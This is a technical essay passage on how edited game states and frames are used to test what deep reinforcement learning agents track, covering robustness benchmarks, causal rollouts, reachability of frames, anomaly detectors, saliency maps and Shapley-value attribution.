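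The random scores come from a player that presses buttons at random. If an agent's score falls from 1,000 to 400 and random play earns 100 in both versions, the change is (300 − 900)/900, or −67%. A change of −100% means the agent is now no better than random play.

Every kind of agent did significantly worse across the full set of variations. The researchers looked more closely at 15 games, with one variation of each. The most robust image-based agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the others generally lost more. But IMPALA's average on the modified games was still above that of expert human players. The raw scores also show how much the effect depends on the particular edit:

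| Change to the game | PPO before | PPO after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
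| StarGunner: flying enemies held still | 29,288 | 4,244 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

Crossing the road in Freeway is trivial when the cars don't move, yet PPO usually failed, while IMPALA did slightly better than with moving cars. PPO's play evidently depends on the cars' movement, but we can't tell from the score how. The chicken might wait for a gap that never comes, or keep walking into a stopped car.

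New colours hardly affected agents that receive a description of the objects, as expected, but most of these agents still did much worse when the gameplay changed. The best of them, SCoBots, which chooses actions with decision trees, did about 20% worse overall.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. Removing the monkeys is another fat-hand intervention, because it makes the climb safe but also removes the agents' main source of points, which is normally punching monkeys. Agents trained on the original game scored zero after this edit. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained from the start on the version without monkeys or coconuts also scored zero, as did agents trained on Donkey Kong without its barrels. The zeros show that the agents hadn't learned to reach the goal, but they aren't good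 evidence that training on the original game taught the agents a misleading shortcut, because training on the changed game didn't help either.

Agents trained on the edited game are a useful control. In a version of Boxing where the player can punch with only one arm, agents trained on the original game averaged 1.9, down from 90.9, while agents trained on the edited version scored 82.2. Since this type of agent can win with one arm, the low score reflects what the original agents had learned. In Kangaroo, a researcher could also measure how high the agent climbs, which doesn't depend on the points for punching.

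Blüml and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They recruited about 130 participants (the paper gives both 128 and 134). Participants practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in two, slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

The contrast between agents and people is real but probably exaggerated. The researchers chose variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well, so the comparison doesn't measure how agents and people would differ on a typical edit. People also always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice, whereas the agents had stopped learning. Still, people did far better than would be expected if they had to learn each variation from scratch.

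### Turning rollouts into a causal model

A fall in score shows that an edit matters, but to claim that an agent tracks something, researchers need to identify which feature affects which behaviour. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate these effects from edited games.

A researcher can treat the agent and its environment as one system with a fixed random seed. The seed, the current state and the agent's memory then determine the next step. The researcher can rewind a rollout, change something and run it forward again with the same seed. Any difference between the new branch and the old one is caused by the edit.

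The researcher next picks a few variables that matter to the question, draws arrows from each one to those it might affect, and estimates the probabilities from many rollouts. Déletang and colleagues use a flat Dirichlet prior, which gives every outcome the same starting weight, as if each had already been seen once. If an agent turned left in all 250 rollouts with a certain set-up and the only alternative was right, the estimate would be 251/252, or 0.996. The estimate never reaches 1, because the agent might still turn right in the next rollout.

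An edit may put the game in a state that it would not have reached by itself. Ordinary rollouts contain no information about what happens after such an edit, so the researcher has to run new ones from the edited state.

One test environment is a small T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only on mazes where each floor type always went with the same side, so it could find the pill by looking at either the floor or the pill itself. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents nearly always reach the pill in ordinary mazes, so watching them there can't reveal which feature they follow.

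Déletang and colleagues therefore switched the pill's position at random while leaving the floor as it was. In a separate test, they changed the floor at random. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 rollouts:

| What the researcher does | Where the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observes mazes with the pill on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Only observes mazes with the pill on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
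| Puts the pill on the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Makes the floor grass | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Makes the floor sand | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A follows the floor and hardly responds to the pill, while agent B follows the pill wherever it is. (These results imply that grass went with the left in agent A's training, although the paper's description of the set-up has it the other way round.)

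The difference between observing and editing lies in how the calculation weights the two kinds of floor. For a pill that the researcher puts on the left, the formula is

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(goes left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f)

The sum runs over grass and sand, and "do" means that the researcher set the pill's position. With the pill on the left, agent A goes left with probability close to 1 on grass and close to 0 on sand. Each floor occurs about half the time, so the result is near 0.5. When the researcher only observes ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the sand case gets no weight and the result is near 1.

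In another maze, Déletang and colleagues moved the agent itself, in a way that avoids the usual problem with such edits. A floor tile at the start indicates which end has the reward, and the agent then walks down a wide corridor where it can see only the tiles around it. It might remember the cue, or it might move to the correct wall straight away and follow that wall, so that its position preserves the information. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall. An agent with internal memory still went to the correct end with probability 0.996. An agent without memory did so with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, though it had almost always succeeded without the push.

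The push also changes the agent's distance from both ends of the maze, but the two explanations imply opposite predictions about where it will go next. The test also gave the right answer for the agent whose design rules out internal memory, which serves as a check on the method.

These mazes are tiny, and the researchers knew how they had trained each agent. They could spot the misleading floor by eye, but they don't expect that to be possible in general. As with the end wall in CoinRun, someone has to think of the rival explanation before testing it, and Déletang and colleagues say it's unclear how to automate this. They also give no margins of error for their estimates. This matters little when distinguishing 0.5 from 0.996, but it could matter a great deal for a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, which could easily not occur in 1,000 rollouts.

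## When does an edit produce a frame the agent could never encounter?

Moving an agent to the other side of a corridor puts it somewhere it could have walked to. Shifting Breakout's bricks sideways by a few pixels makes a wall that play would never produce, although a simulator can continue from it. A half-blurred ball doesn't correspond to any state of the game. Any of these edits may make an agent behave strangely, but for different reasons.

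### Four nested sets of frames

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted a game's states by how an agent could get to them. S is the set of valid states, those for which the game's rules determine what can happen next. P_π(s) is the probability that an agent following policy π from a normal start will ever be in state s, and α is a small positive threshold.

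| Set | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | S_on = {s : P_π(s) > α} | This agent arrives there when it plays as trained |
| Reachable | S_reachable = {s : P_π′(s) > α for some policy π′} | Some way of playing arrives there |
| Off-policy | S_off = S_reachable − S_on | Some way of playing arrives there, but this agent doesn't |
| Unreachable | S_unreachable = S − S_reachable | The state is valid, but no way of playing arrives there |

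They illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent starts from a fixed square and every move takes it right, either straight or diagonally. It can never get to the top left corner. But if someone put it there, it could still walk to the goal, so the corner is unreachable but valid.

Applying the rendering function F to these states gives sets of frames, each inside the next:

F(S_on) ⊆ F(S_reachable) ⊆ F(S) ⊂ all pixel arrays

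F(S), the set of renderable frames, is tiny compared with the set of all pixel arrays. An Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can hold at most 2^1,024 combinations of values, while an 84×84 image with 256 shades of grey has 2^56,448 possible versions. The emulator stores a little more state elsewhere, but this hardly changes the comparison. Witty and colleagues wouldn't expect any agent to play well from random pixels.

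Whether an agent could encounter a frame depends partly on how the researcher defines the game. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions in the training levels has any chance of leading to it. A level with a new background colour is unreachable because no action can change the background. CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle are also unreachable if the coin was always at the right-hand end during training.

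Whether an edited frame is valid depends on what the simulator stores. A Breakout program that stores a position for every brick can draw a wall shifted by three pixels, but one that stores only which bricks are left may have no state that produces this frame.

Different states can also produce the same frame. Reversing the ball's velocity in Pong doesn't change the current frame, so an edited state can look ordinary until the next one.

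### Where each kind of edit can land

After a state edit, the simulator draws the frame, so the frame is renderable as long as the new values are valid, but it may not be reachable. An observation edit can produce a frame in any of the four sets. For example, painting the Pong ball neatly at a height where it often appears may produce a frame that the agent sees in every game.

A blur or a grey patch usually introduces pixels that the game never draws. This is the most obvious way for an observation edit to produce a frame the game cannot render, and comparing the edited image with a few real frames normally reveals it.

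Contradictions between objects are harder to spot because each object looks right on its own. If an edit paints ten bricks back into a Breakout wall but leaves the score alone, the score is too high for the number of missing bricks, and no way of playing leads to this combination. Whether the game could draw it depends on how the program stores the score. If the program computes the score by counting missing bricks, no state produces the mismatch. If the score is a separate variable, a state edit can produce it. Similarly, one of Atrey and colleagues' edits in Amidar set the score to 3,000 at the start and then lowered it at every step. The game could draw those frames, even though no real game of Amidar looks like that. By contrast, it could draw the generated Seaquest frame with two submarines only if its variables included a second submarine.

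A frame can look wrong and still be genuine. Tosch and colleagues noticed that an enemy was missing from some original Amidar frames, which the console's limit on what it can draw in a single frame explains. That limit would not explain the absence if a researcher painted the enemy out of every frame for several seconds.

### Frame stacks with impossible motion

When an agent receives four frames at once, the combination can be impossible even if each frame is possible on its own. In the table below, a Pong ball is falling by 2 units per frame and a researcher wants to move it to height 20. The heights are invented and measured downwards from the top of the screen.

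| How the stack came about | Oldest frame | Next | Next | Latest frame | Motion it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | Falling by 2 |
| Latest frame painted | 54 | 56 | 58 | 20 | Jumps up by 38 |
| Ball moved in the game, no further play | 54 | 56 | 58 | 20 | Jumps up by 38 |
| Ball moved in the game, three more frames played | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | Falling by 2 |
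| One painted frame copied four times | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Hangs still |
| All four frames painted | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | Falling by 2 |
| Only the older three frames painted | 66 | 64 | 62 | 60 | Rising by 2 |

A stack with ball heights 54, 56, 58, 20 shows the ball moving at 19 times its usual speed in the opposite direction. If the agent then presses "up", it may be responding to the ball's new height or to its apparent speed. Moving the ball in the game creates the same jump, which stays in the stack until three more frames have been played.

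Filling the stack with four copies of one frame removes the jump between frames, but it also removes all motion. Huber and colleagues filled their agents' stacks this way when they tested generated frames. A simulator that accepts a speed of zero might be able to render such a stack, but the agent wouldn't see it during a rally because the ball doesn't stop.

Editing only the older frames in the stack reverses the ball's apparent direction and leaves the latest frame unchanged. A researcher who checks only the latest frame would find nothing wrong, even if the full stack could never occur in the game. This stack could occur, since a rising ball at height 60 is ordinary in Pong.

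A researcher can get a consistent stack from a state edit by making the change a few frames early. If the ball is placed at 14, three more frames of play bring it to 20, and the stack then holds 14, 16, 18 and 20. The agent's paddle may move during those frames, so the researcher must also choose which actions to play. Witty and colleagues avoided this problem by making all their edits to unreachable states before play began, so no stack mixed frames from before and after an edit.

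### Memory conflicts and edits that vanish

A recurrent agent chooses its action from the current frame and its memory of earlier ones, so even an unaltered frame can be inconsistent with what the agent has already seen. For example, if a real Pong frame from late in one game is shown to the agent early in another, the agent's memory will be of a different rally. Letting the game run on from an edited state reduces the conflict, but no fixed number of frames is guaranteed to remove it. A cleaner method is to start a new game with the edit already in place and the agent's memory blank.

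Some tests deliberately make an agent's position conflict with its memory. Déletang and colleagues pushed an agent to the opposite wall of the corridor to find out which of the two it followed. The agent could have walked to the new position, so its response is easier to interpret than a response to an impossible frame.

An edit that lasts only one frame creates another inconsistency. If someone paints the ball at 20 for one frame, the next stack reads 56, 58, 20, 62, so the ball appears to jump away and back. A state edit can have the same effect. In Amidar, a moved enemy jumps back to its loop, so the stack shows it in its normal place, somewhere else for one frame, and then in its normal place again.

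### When a painted frame is as good as a rendered one

In one Breakout experiment, Atrey and colleagues edited the game's state to shift the bricks sideways. They point out that a researcher without access to the state could make each of these changes by editing pixels, though with more work.

For a single action, the two methods are then equivalent. Let s be the original state, s′ the state with shifted bricks, and M the painting. If M(F(s)) = F(s′), and the older frames and any memory are also the same, then

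π(M(F(s))) = π(F(s′))

The network receives identical numbers, so it computes identical outputs. A saliency map made with the same method and settings is also identical, since it depends only on the network and its input.

The two methods differ during a rollout, as they did for the Pong ball. With painted bricks, the ball bounces off the real bricks, a few pixels from where the agent sees them, so it may turn back in what looks like empty space.

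Atrey and colleagues use "distortion" for edits that change pixels but not the game's state, and describe the edits behind saliency maps as inconsistent with the rendering process. That is right for a blur, but if a researcher perfectly paints a wall of shifted bricks into the frame, the edit also leaves the game's state unchanged, and the frame is still consistent with F. For a single action, it matters whether the game could have drawn the input, not whether the researcher used the simulator to make it.

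### One filled segment in Amidar

Witty and colleagues' experiments with Amidar provide the clearest case of a valid but unreachable state. In Amidar, the player earns reward the first time it covers each line segment. Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the game began and changed nothing else. The trained agent then earned an order of magnitude less reward.

If anything, the edit should have helped the agent, because it had one fewer segment to cover before finishing the level. No player could have reached this state, because a player fills a segment by walking along it, and by then the player and the enemies would have left their starting positions. Yet the picture looks normal enough that a person who knew the game would hardly notice the difference.

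The wider experiments are better evidence than a single run, which could be a fluke. Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, their own simulator of the game, which lets a researcher choose which of the 88 segments are filled and where the player and the five enemies are. They trained a DQN with several later improvements until its reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions.

To produce off-policy states, they let something other than the agent's policy control the start of the game, and then handed over at one of nine points between step 100 and step 900:

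- The agent played normally and then took 10 or 20 random actions.
- A different trained agent played the opening.
- A person played the opening. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers used 75 of the longer action sequences.

They made five kinds of edit to produce unreachable states. An agent could earn less reward after an edit because the edited game offers less, so they also trained new agents on each edited version. The table gives the new agents' reward in the version they trained on, as a percentage of what the original agent earned in the normal game.

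| Edit before play began | Reward of agents trained with the edit |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Start the player on a random free tile, not right next to an enemy | 90% |
| Fill between one and four segments that don't touch | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove between one and four enemies | 14% |

An agent can therefore learn to do at least reasonably well in four of the five versions. The 14% result is strange, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Given that result, a low reward after removing enemies is weak evidence about the original agent.

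The original agent did worst when the researchers filled segments or moved the player, though the 77% and 90% show that neither change makes the game very hard. In both cases the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without covering any segments.

Witty and colleagues also measured how well the agent judged its own prospects. The value estimate error is

error = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

where v̂(s) is the reward that the agent's network predicts from state s and v_π(s) is what the agent goes on to earn. This helps when a state is hopeless, because an agent that predicts zero and earns zero has understood its position. In the normal game the errors were small and roughly balanced around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states the agent always overestimated, and it overestimated most where it earned least. The plotted runs from unreachable states were shorter than those from off-policy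 states, with larger errors.

The agent may have stood still because the edited states were unfamiliar to its network. The researchers compared the activity of the network's last layer in the edited states with its activity in training. The states with filled segments or a moved player were the furthest from anything in training, and the agent's performance fell as this distance grew. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

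Changing the agent's training helped only to some extent. Longer training slightly reduced how well it coped with edits, and a smaller network slightly improved it. Starting every training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the agent's reward after human openings and after all five kinds of edit that produced unreachable states.

The random actions can't have shown the agent any unreachable state, but they did show it many more reachable ones. Weltevrede and colleagues later suggested how this could help. In their small maze, the background colour matched the correct move along the best routes, so an agent that saw little beyond those routes could rely on the colour. An agent that explored more of the maze saw each colour paired with different correct moves, and it coped better with colours it had never seen. However, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*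 (2024) points out that an agent can act perfectly in every reachable state and still fail in an unreachable one.

Witty and colleagues' results come from one game with a fixed start and no randomness, which makes memorising easy. The journal version, *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (2021), concentrates on DQNs. That caution is sensible, because DQN's performance also collapsed when Blüml and colleagues shifted the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, while PPO's did not.

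### Checking whether a frame is renderable

To check an edited frame, a researcher can work out which state the frame shows, set the simulator to that state, render it and compare the two images. It is best to compare them after both have been downscaled and converted to greyscale in the same way as the agent's input. If they match exactly, the frame is renderable.

A mismatch is less conclusive, because the researcher may have picked the wrong state. For a frame stack, the researcher also has to guess the ball's velocity, because the simulator must start three frames earlier and play forward to the present. If the simulator is a rewrite of the original game, a match shows only that the rewrite can draw the frame. A match also can't show that the frame is reachable. For example, an Amidar frame with one filled segment passes this check even though it is unreachable in play.

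### Searching for a way to reach it

If the exact edited frame appears in a recording of ordinary games, it is reachable, and if the agent under test played those games, the agent has encountered it. The frame's absence doesn't prove that it is unreachable, because the recording may be too short.

Exact matches are rare, so researchers usually look for near ones, which can mislead. Two Pong frames with the ball at opposite ends of the screen differ in only a few pixels, so a pixel comparison would count them as a near match. Comparing the network's internal features, as Witty and colleagues did, gives more weight to what the network responds to. But if the network ignores an object completely, an impossible frame can have nearly the same features as a possible one.

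Another approach is to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the state. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, start from the current state and try actions in the simulator, building a tree of the states that follow. Their reachability score is the number of actions needed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a state the search doesn't find gets a 1.

They used this to test states that GANterfactual-RL (Huber and colleagues' method) generated for agents in two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. In the other, Frozen Lake, it has to cross a slippery grid.

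| Game | Method | States that obey the rules | Reachability score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | GANterfactual-RL | 76% | 0.98 |
| Dragon | RACCER | 100% | 0.13 |
| Frozen Lake | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 1.0 |
| Frozen Lake | RACCER | 100% | 0.15 |

In Frozen Lake, all the generated states obeyed the rules, but the rules counted any grid with an agent and a goal as realistic. The search found practically none of the generated states. In the dragon game, the generator often added or removed trees and walls. When the agent in that game had trained for a tenth as long, only 47% of the generated states obeyed the rules.

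RACCER has an advantage in this comparison because it only returns states that its search has found. It finds no answer in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, though in most of those a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

A score of 1 doesn't prove that a state is unreachable, because the search looked at most 20 actions ahead. An Atari game with six actions has about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of 20 actions, and if each action lasts four frames, they cover only 1.3 seconds of play. The search also starts from the current state. A Breakout frame with more bricks than the current one may be impossible to reach from that state, even if it is easy to reach from the start of a game. Gajcin and colleagues describe a later variant of RACCER that changes the agent's past actions instead, so it can find states that the agent could have reached but didn't.

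### What an anomaly detector misses

A researcher without a simulator can train a detector on normal play and see whether it flags the edited input. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted each one to 30 normal runs, then changed the data in nine ways, starting at a fixed point in each run.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered step a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the best results of any detector for four of the changes:

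| Change | Best AUROC | Similar edit to a game |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every reading | 0.999 | Noise or other pixels the game never draws |
| Some readings shuffled across time | 0.999 | Objects that contradict each other |
| Readings replaced by ones from up to ten steps earlier | 0.697 | A genuine frame at the wrong moment |
| The main engine moves the lander by a different amount | 0.636 | A changed rule |

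The delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is normal on its own, so a detector that looks at readings one at a time can't find them. The best detector predicts the next reading from the previous reading and the action. A real frame that conflicts with an agent's memory is likely to escape detection too, because it also looks normal on its own. The 0.999 for shuffled readings may be too encouraging, since shuffling makes the readings jump from one step to the next, while a wrong score that stays on the screen wouldn't.

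The lander's readings are eight numbers, not images, so these results carry over to painted frames only loosely. Tests on images have often used crude changes. *DEEDEE* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that altered Pong frames with random noise and motion blur, among other things. A detector could catch all of these and still miss a ball painted neatly in the wrong place. The detector in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks at several steps together, but the researcher fixes the length of its window in advance, so it may miss a conflict between frames that are further apart than that.

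Detectors can also flag playable frames. They learn what is normal from the agent's own games, so they may flag an off-policy state that a beginner would reach, or an Amidar board with one segment already filled.

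## Why do responses to impossible frames mislead about what an agent tracks?

Atrey and colleagues warn that a network's function "may not be well-defined" on images that the game could never draw. The function is strictly defined there, because the network returns numbers for any input, but nothing in the game determines what those numbers should be. Training rewards an agent only for what it does in frames that the game draws, so two networks can give the same outputs on all of those frames and different outputs on every other image.

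### Two Pong agents with opposite maps

Take two Pong agents, A and B, and a shade of grey that the game never draws. Let h(x) be A's logits for the frames x that it receives, and let g(x) be the number of pixels in the forbidden shade. B's logits for "up", "down" and "stay" are

B(x) = h(x) + g(x) × (0.06, 0, 0)

On every frame the game can draw, g is 0 and the two agents have identical logits. They therefore play identically, including after any state edit, because the game draws those frames too.

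Suppose the ball is above the paddle, and a researcher covers a 5×5 square with the forbidden grey. The numbers in this example are invented. The saliency score is half the squared change in the logits, as in Greydanus and colleagues' maps.

| What the agent receives | A's logits | A's saliency | B's logits | B's saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | |
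| Patch over the ball | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.125 | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0 |
| Patch over empty background | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0 | 3.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.125 |

Agent A's map is bright on the ball and dark on the background, and agent B's is the reverse. Yet moving the ball in the game changes both agents' play in the same way, so they track it equally well. A researcher with only B's map would probably report that B ignores the ball.

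An agent that mistook any odd blob for its target would look less contrived than B and have a similar map. Some of Dai and colleagues' robot arms made roughly this mistake with a blur.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* how many different models can give the same outputs on real data. Suppose that d hidden causes produce a model's n input features, with almost no noise. Real data then satisfy n − d constraints, each an expression that equals zero. Adding any of these expressions to any of the n inputs changes the model's formula but not its outputs on real data. Every model therefore belongs to an n(n − d)-dimensional family of models that give the same outputs on real data. For an 84×84 image drawn from eight variables, the family has about 50 million dimensions, though the argument assumes that inputs vary smoothly, and pixels that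 jump between shades fit that assumption only loosely.

They also made such a pair by training a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but a standard method that feeds the network unrealistic inputs now gave sex no importance. Someone could therefore hide an agent's dependence on a feature from a saliency map while leaving its play almost unchanged. The researchers made this pair deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

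The construction has a limit, and it works in favour of covering things up. Let x and y be two real inputs that differ only in where the ball is, and let one solid patch cover both positions in every frame of the stack. Once covered, the two inputs are identical, so the network gives them the same output. If its outputs for x and y were different, this shared output can't match both, and the saliency scores must satisfy

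S(x) + S(y) ≥ ¼ ‖logits(x) − logits(y)‖²

If the patch leaves the output unchanged in both cases, the agent doesn't distinguish x from y, however strange the patch looks. A blur doesn't guarantee this because it leaves a trace of the ball. A small patch that follows the ball doesn't either, because its position reveals where the ball is.

### Reacting to the patch

The false positives come from adding two reactions together. Let "no ball" stand for the frame that the game itself would draw without a ball. For a patch over the ball, the change in the logits is

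logits(patched) − logits(original) = [logits(patched) − logits(no ball)] + [logits(no ball) − logits(original)]

The left-hand bracket is the reaction to the patch, and the right-hand bracket is the reaction to the missing ball. A saliency map shows only the size of their sum. For B, the patch raises the logit for "up" by 1.5 and the missing ball lowers it by 1.5, so the two cancel and the map is dark. When the patch covers empty background, nothing is missing, so B's entire score is a reaction to grey pixels.

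A researcher can estimate the reaction to the patch by placing it on a bare part of the screen nearby. This would reveal B, but it assumes that a network reacts to a patch in the same way everywhere. Rendering the frame without the ball measures the right-hand bracket directly. In Huber and colleagues' benchmark, the same agents' maps did well or badly depending on whether the filler was black or grey, which suggests that reactions to the patch are often large.

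### Hiding one of two cues

False negatives can occur even when the edit is perfect. Suppose an agent goes right if it sees either a coin or a wall on its right. When both are visible, hiding either one doesn't change the agent's action because the other is still there. A map made by covering one object at a time is therefore dark everywhere, even though the agent would stop going right if both were hidden.

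Removing only the coin in the game itself would give the same null result. The researcher has to remove both cues, or make them disagree by putting the coin on the left and the wall on the right. (A recurrent agent's memory of where the ball was heading is a redundant cue of this kind.)

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are one way to divide credit between such cues. Features are added one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. If the coin is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the wall adds nothing. The credit is reversed if the wall is added first, so each gets ½. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and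 a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each gets a third of the credit.

The calculation needs the network's output when some features are missing, but the network requires a value for every feature. The researcher has to fill in substitute values, which can again produce an impossible frame.

### True to the model, or true to the data?

A marginal fill draws the missing feature from all the data, regardless of the visible features, so it can put a coin where no level has one. A conditional fill keeps to combinations that occur because it draws the missing feature only from cases that match the visible ones.

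Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal fill with a small example. Imagine a game in which the coin and the wall are both on the right in half the levels and both on the left in the rest. The network's output is 1 if the coin is on the right and 0 otherwise, and it doesn't use the wall at all. In a level with both on the right, the credit is:

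| Feature | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | ½ | ¼ |
| Wall | 0 | ¼ |

When neither the coin's position nor the wall's is known, the network's average output is ½. Under the conditional fill, fixing the wall on the right raises the average to 1, because the coin must then be on the right too. The conditional fill therefore credits the wall for indicating where the coin is, although this network ignores the wall. The marginal fill avoids this mistake, but only by running the network on nonexistent levels where the coin and wall are on opposite sides.

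Janzing and colleagues accept impossible inputs because they distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, however the objects in the world are related. To learn what one number does, a researcher should set it and let the others vary as they normally do. In a game, an observation edit sets the numbers that go into the network, while a state edit sets the true features. Their argument therefore supports observation edits as tests of the network, but it doesn't extend to claims about the game. They say explicitly that they aren't discussing how features affect one another outside the computer.

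They also report experiments in which the marginal fill came closer to the right answer. This result was almost guaranteed, because they used linear models and defined the right answer by a formula that the marginal fill matches exactly for such models.

Frye and colleagues give a stronger example for the conditional side. They generated data with 20 features that were all noisy copies of one hidden value, except that in 1% of cases the first five copied the opposite value. A program learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to those five features, but the marginal fill failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most. It failed because it spliced unrelated cases together, which created new outliers. An agent that had learned to detect when objects on the screen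 contradict each other would cause the same problem.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional fills depends on the question. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model uses. When the applicant's top-ranked details were reset to average values, the predicted risk of default fell faster if the marginal fill had produced the ranking. This test also favours the marginal fill because the bank's model was close to linear. A biologist cares about genes rather than a particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional fill recovered more of the 40 because it shared credit across the group.

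*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the choice as still under debate. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two by separating the model's effects from those of correlations between features.

Neither fill is enough to support a claim about what an agent tracks. The conditional fill correctly gives agents A and B the same explanation, because it never runs them on a frame with forbidden grey. But it also never separates the coin from the wall if the two are never apart in the game, so it can't distinguish an agent that follows the coin from one that follows the wall. The marginal fill can distinguish them, but its result may reflect how the network reacts to impossible frames. With a simulator, a researcher can instead move the coin and let the game render the resulting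 frame.

### Shapley values for an agent that acts

Earlier researchers had applied standard Shapley software to trained agents. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, objected that this software treats the features as independent and so runs the agent on states that may never occur. They use a conditional fill based on the agent's own play. If C is the set of visible features, the probability of action a is

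π_C(a | s) = Σ p^π(s′ | s_C) × π(a | s′)

The sum runs over the states s′ that match the visible features and includes no impossible states. In this sum, p^π gives more weight to states the agent visits more often.

They also show that "important" can mean several things for an agent. In one small grid, the best move is north from every square, and the expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. An agent that didn't know its position would predict 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets a value of −0.5. But the agent would have gone north anyway and earned the same return. A bright region on a critic's saliency map may likewise show only what changes the predicted return, not what changes the agent's behavior.

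The agent's action can also mislead. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign determines which way the agent turns but doesn't affect how well it performs.

Their 2025 paper develops this into separate explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions, with illustrative examples. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the calculations practical for larger problems by training a model to estimate the values. *cc-Shapley: Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context* (2026) is, judging by its title, an argument for restoring cause and effect to measures of feature importance.

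To settle which fill better predicts an agent's behaviour in a changed game, researchers would need agents whose cue they already know, such as Déletang and colleagues' maze agents. One of these followed the floor instead of the pill. The two cues always agreed in its training mazes, so the conditional fill would have to wrongly give them equal credit there.

### The case for unfamiliar frames

A test shouldn't be dismissed just because its frames are unfamiliar, since any test that separates two perfectly correlated features must show the agent something that training didn't. In CoinRun, an agent that pursues the coin and one that simply runs right can act the same way on every training frame. They differ only when someone moves the coin, which makes the frames unfamiliar. Rejecting all such tests would mean rejecting Langosco and colleagues' moved-coin experiment, which is some of the best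 evidence that an agent pursued the wrong goal.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) support part of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, although they recommend against unfamiliar inputs. They point out that, for a single trained network, the replaced features must be why the output changed, because the researcher changed nothing else.

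People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned, but it may not if it relies on inputs unlike those in the training data. Suppose a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher "removes" each word by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask. If the mask never appeared in the training data, that output depends largely on things like the model's random starting weights.

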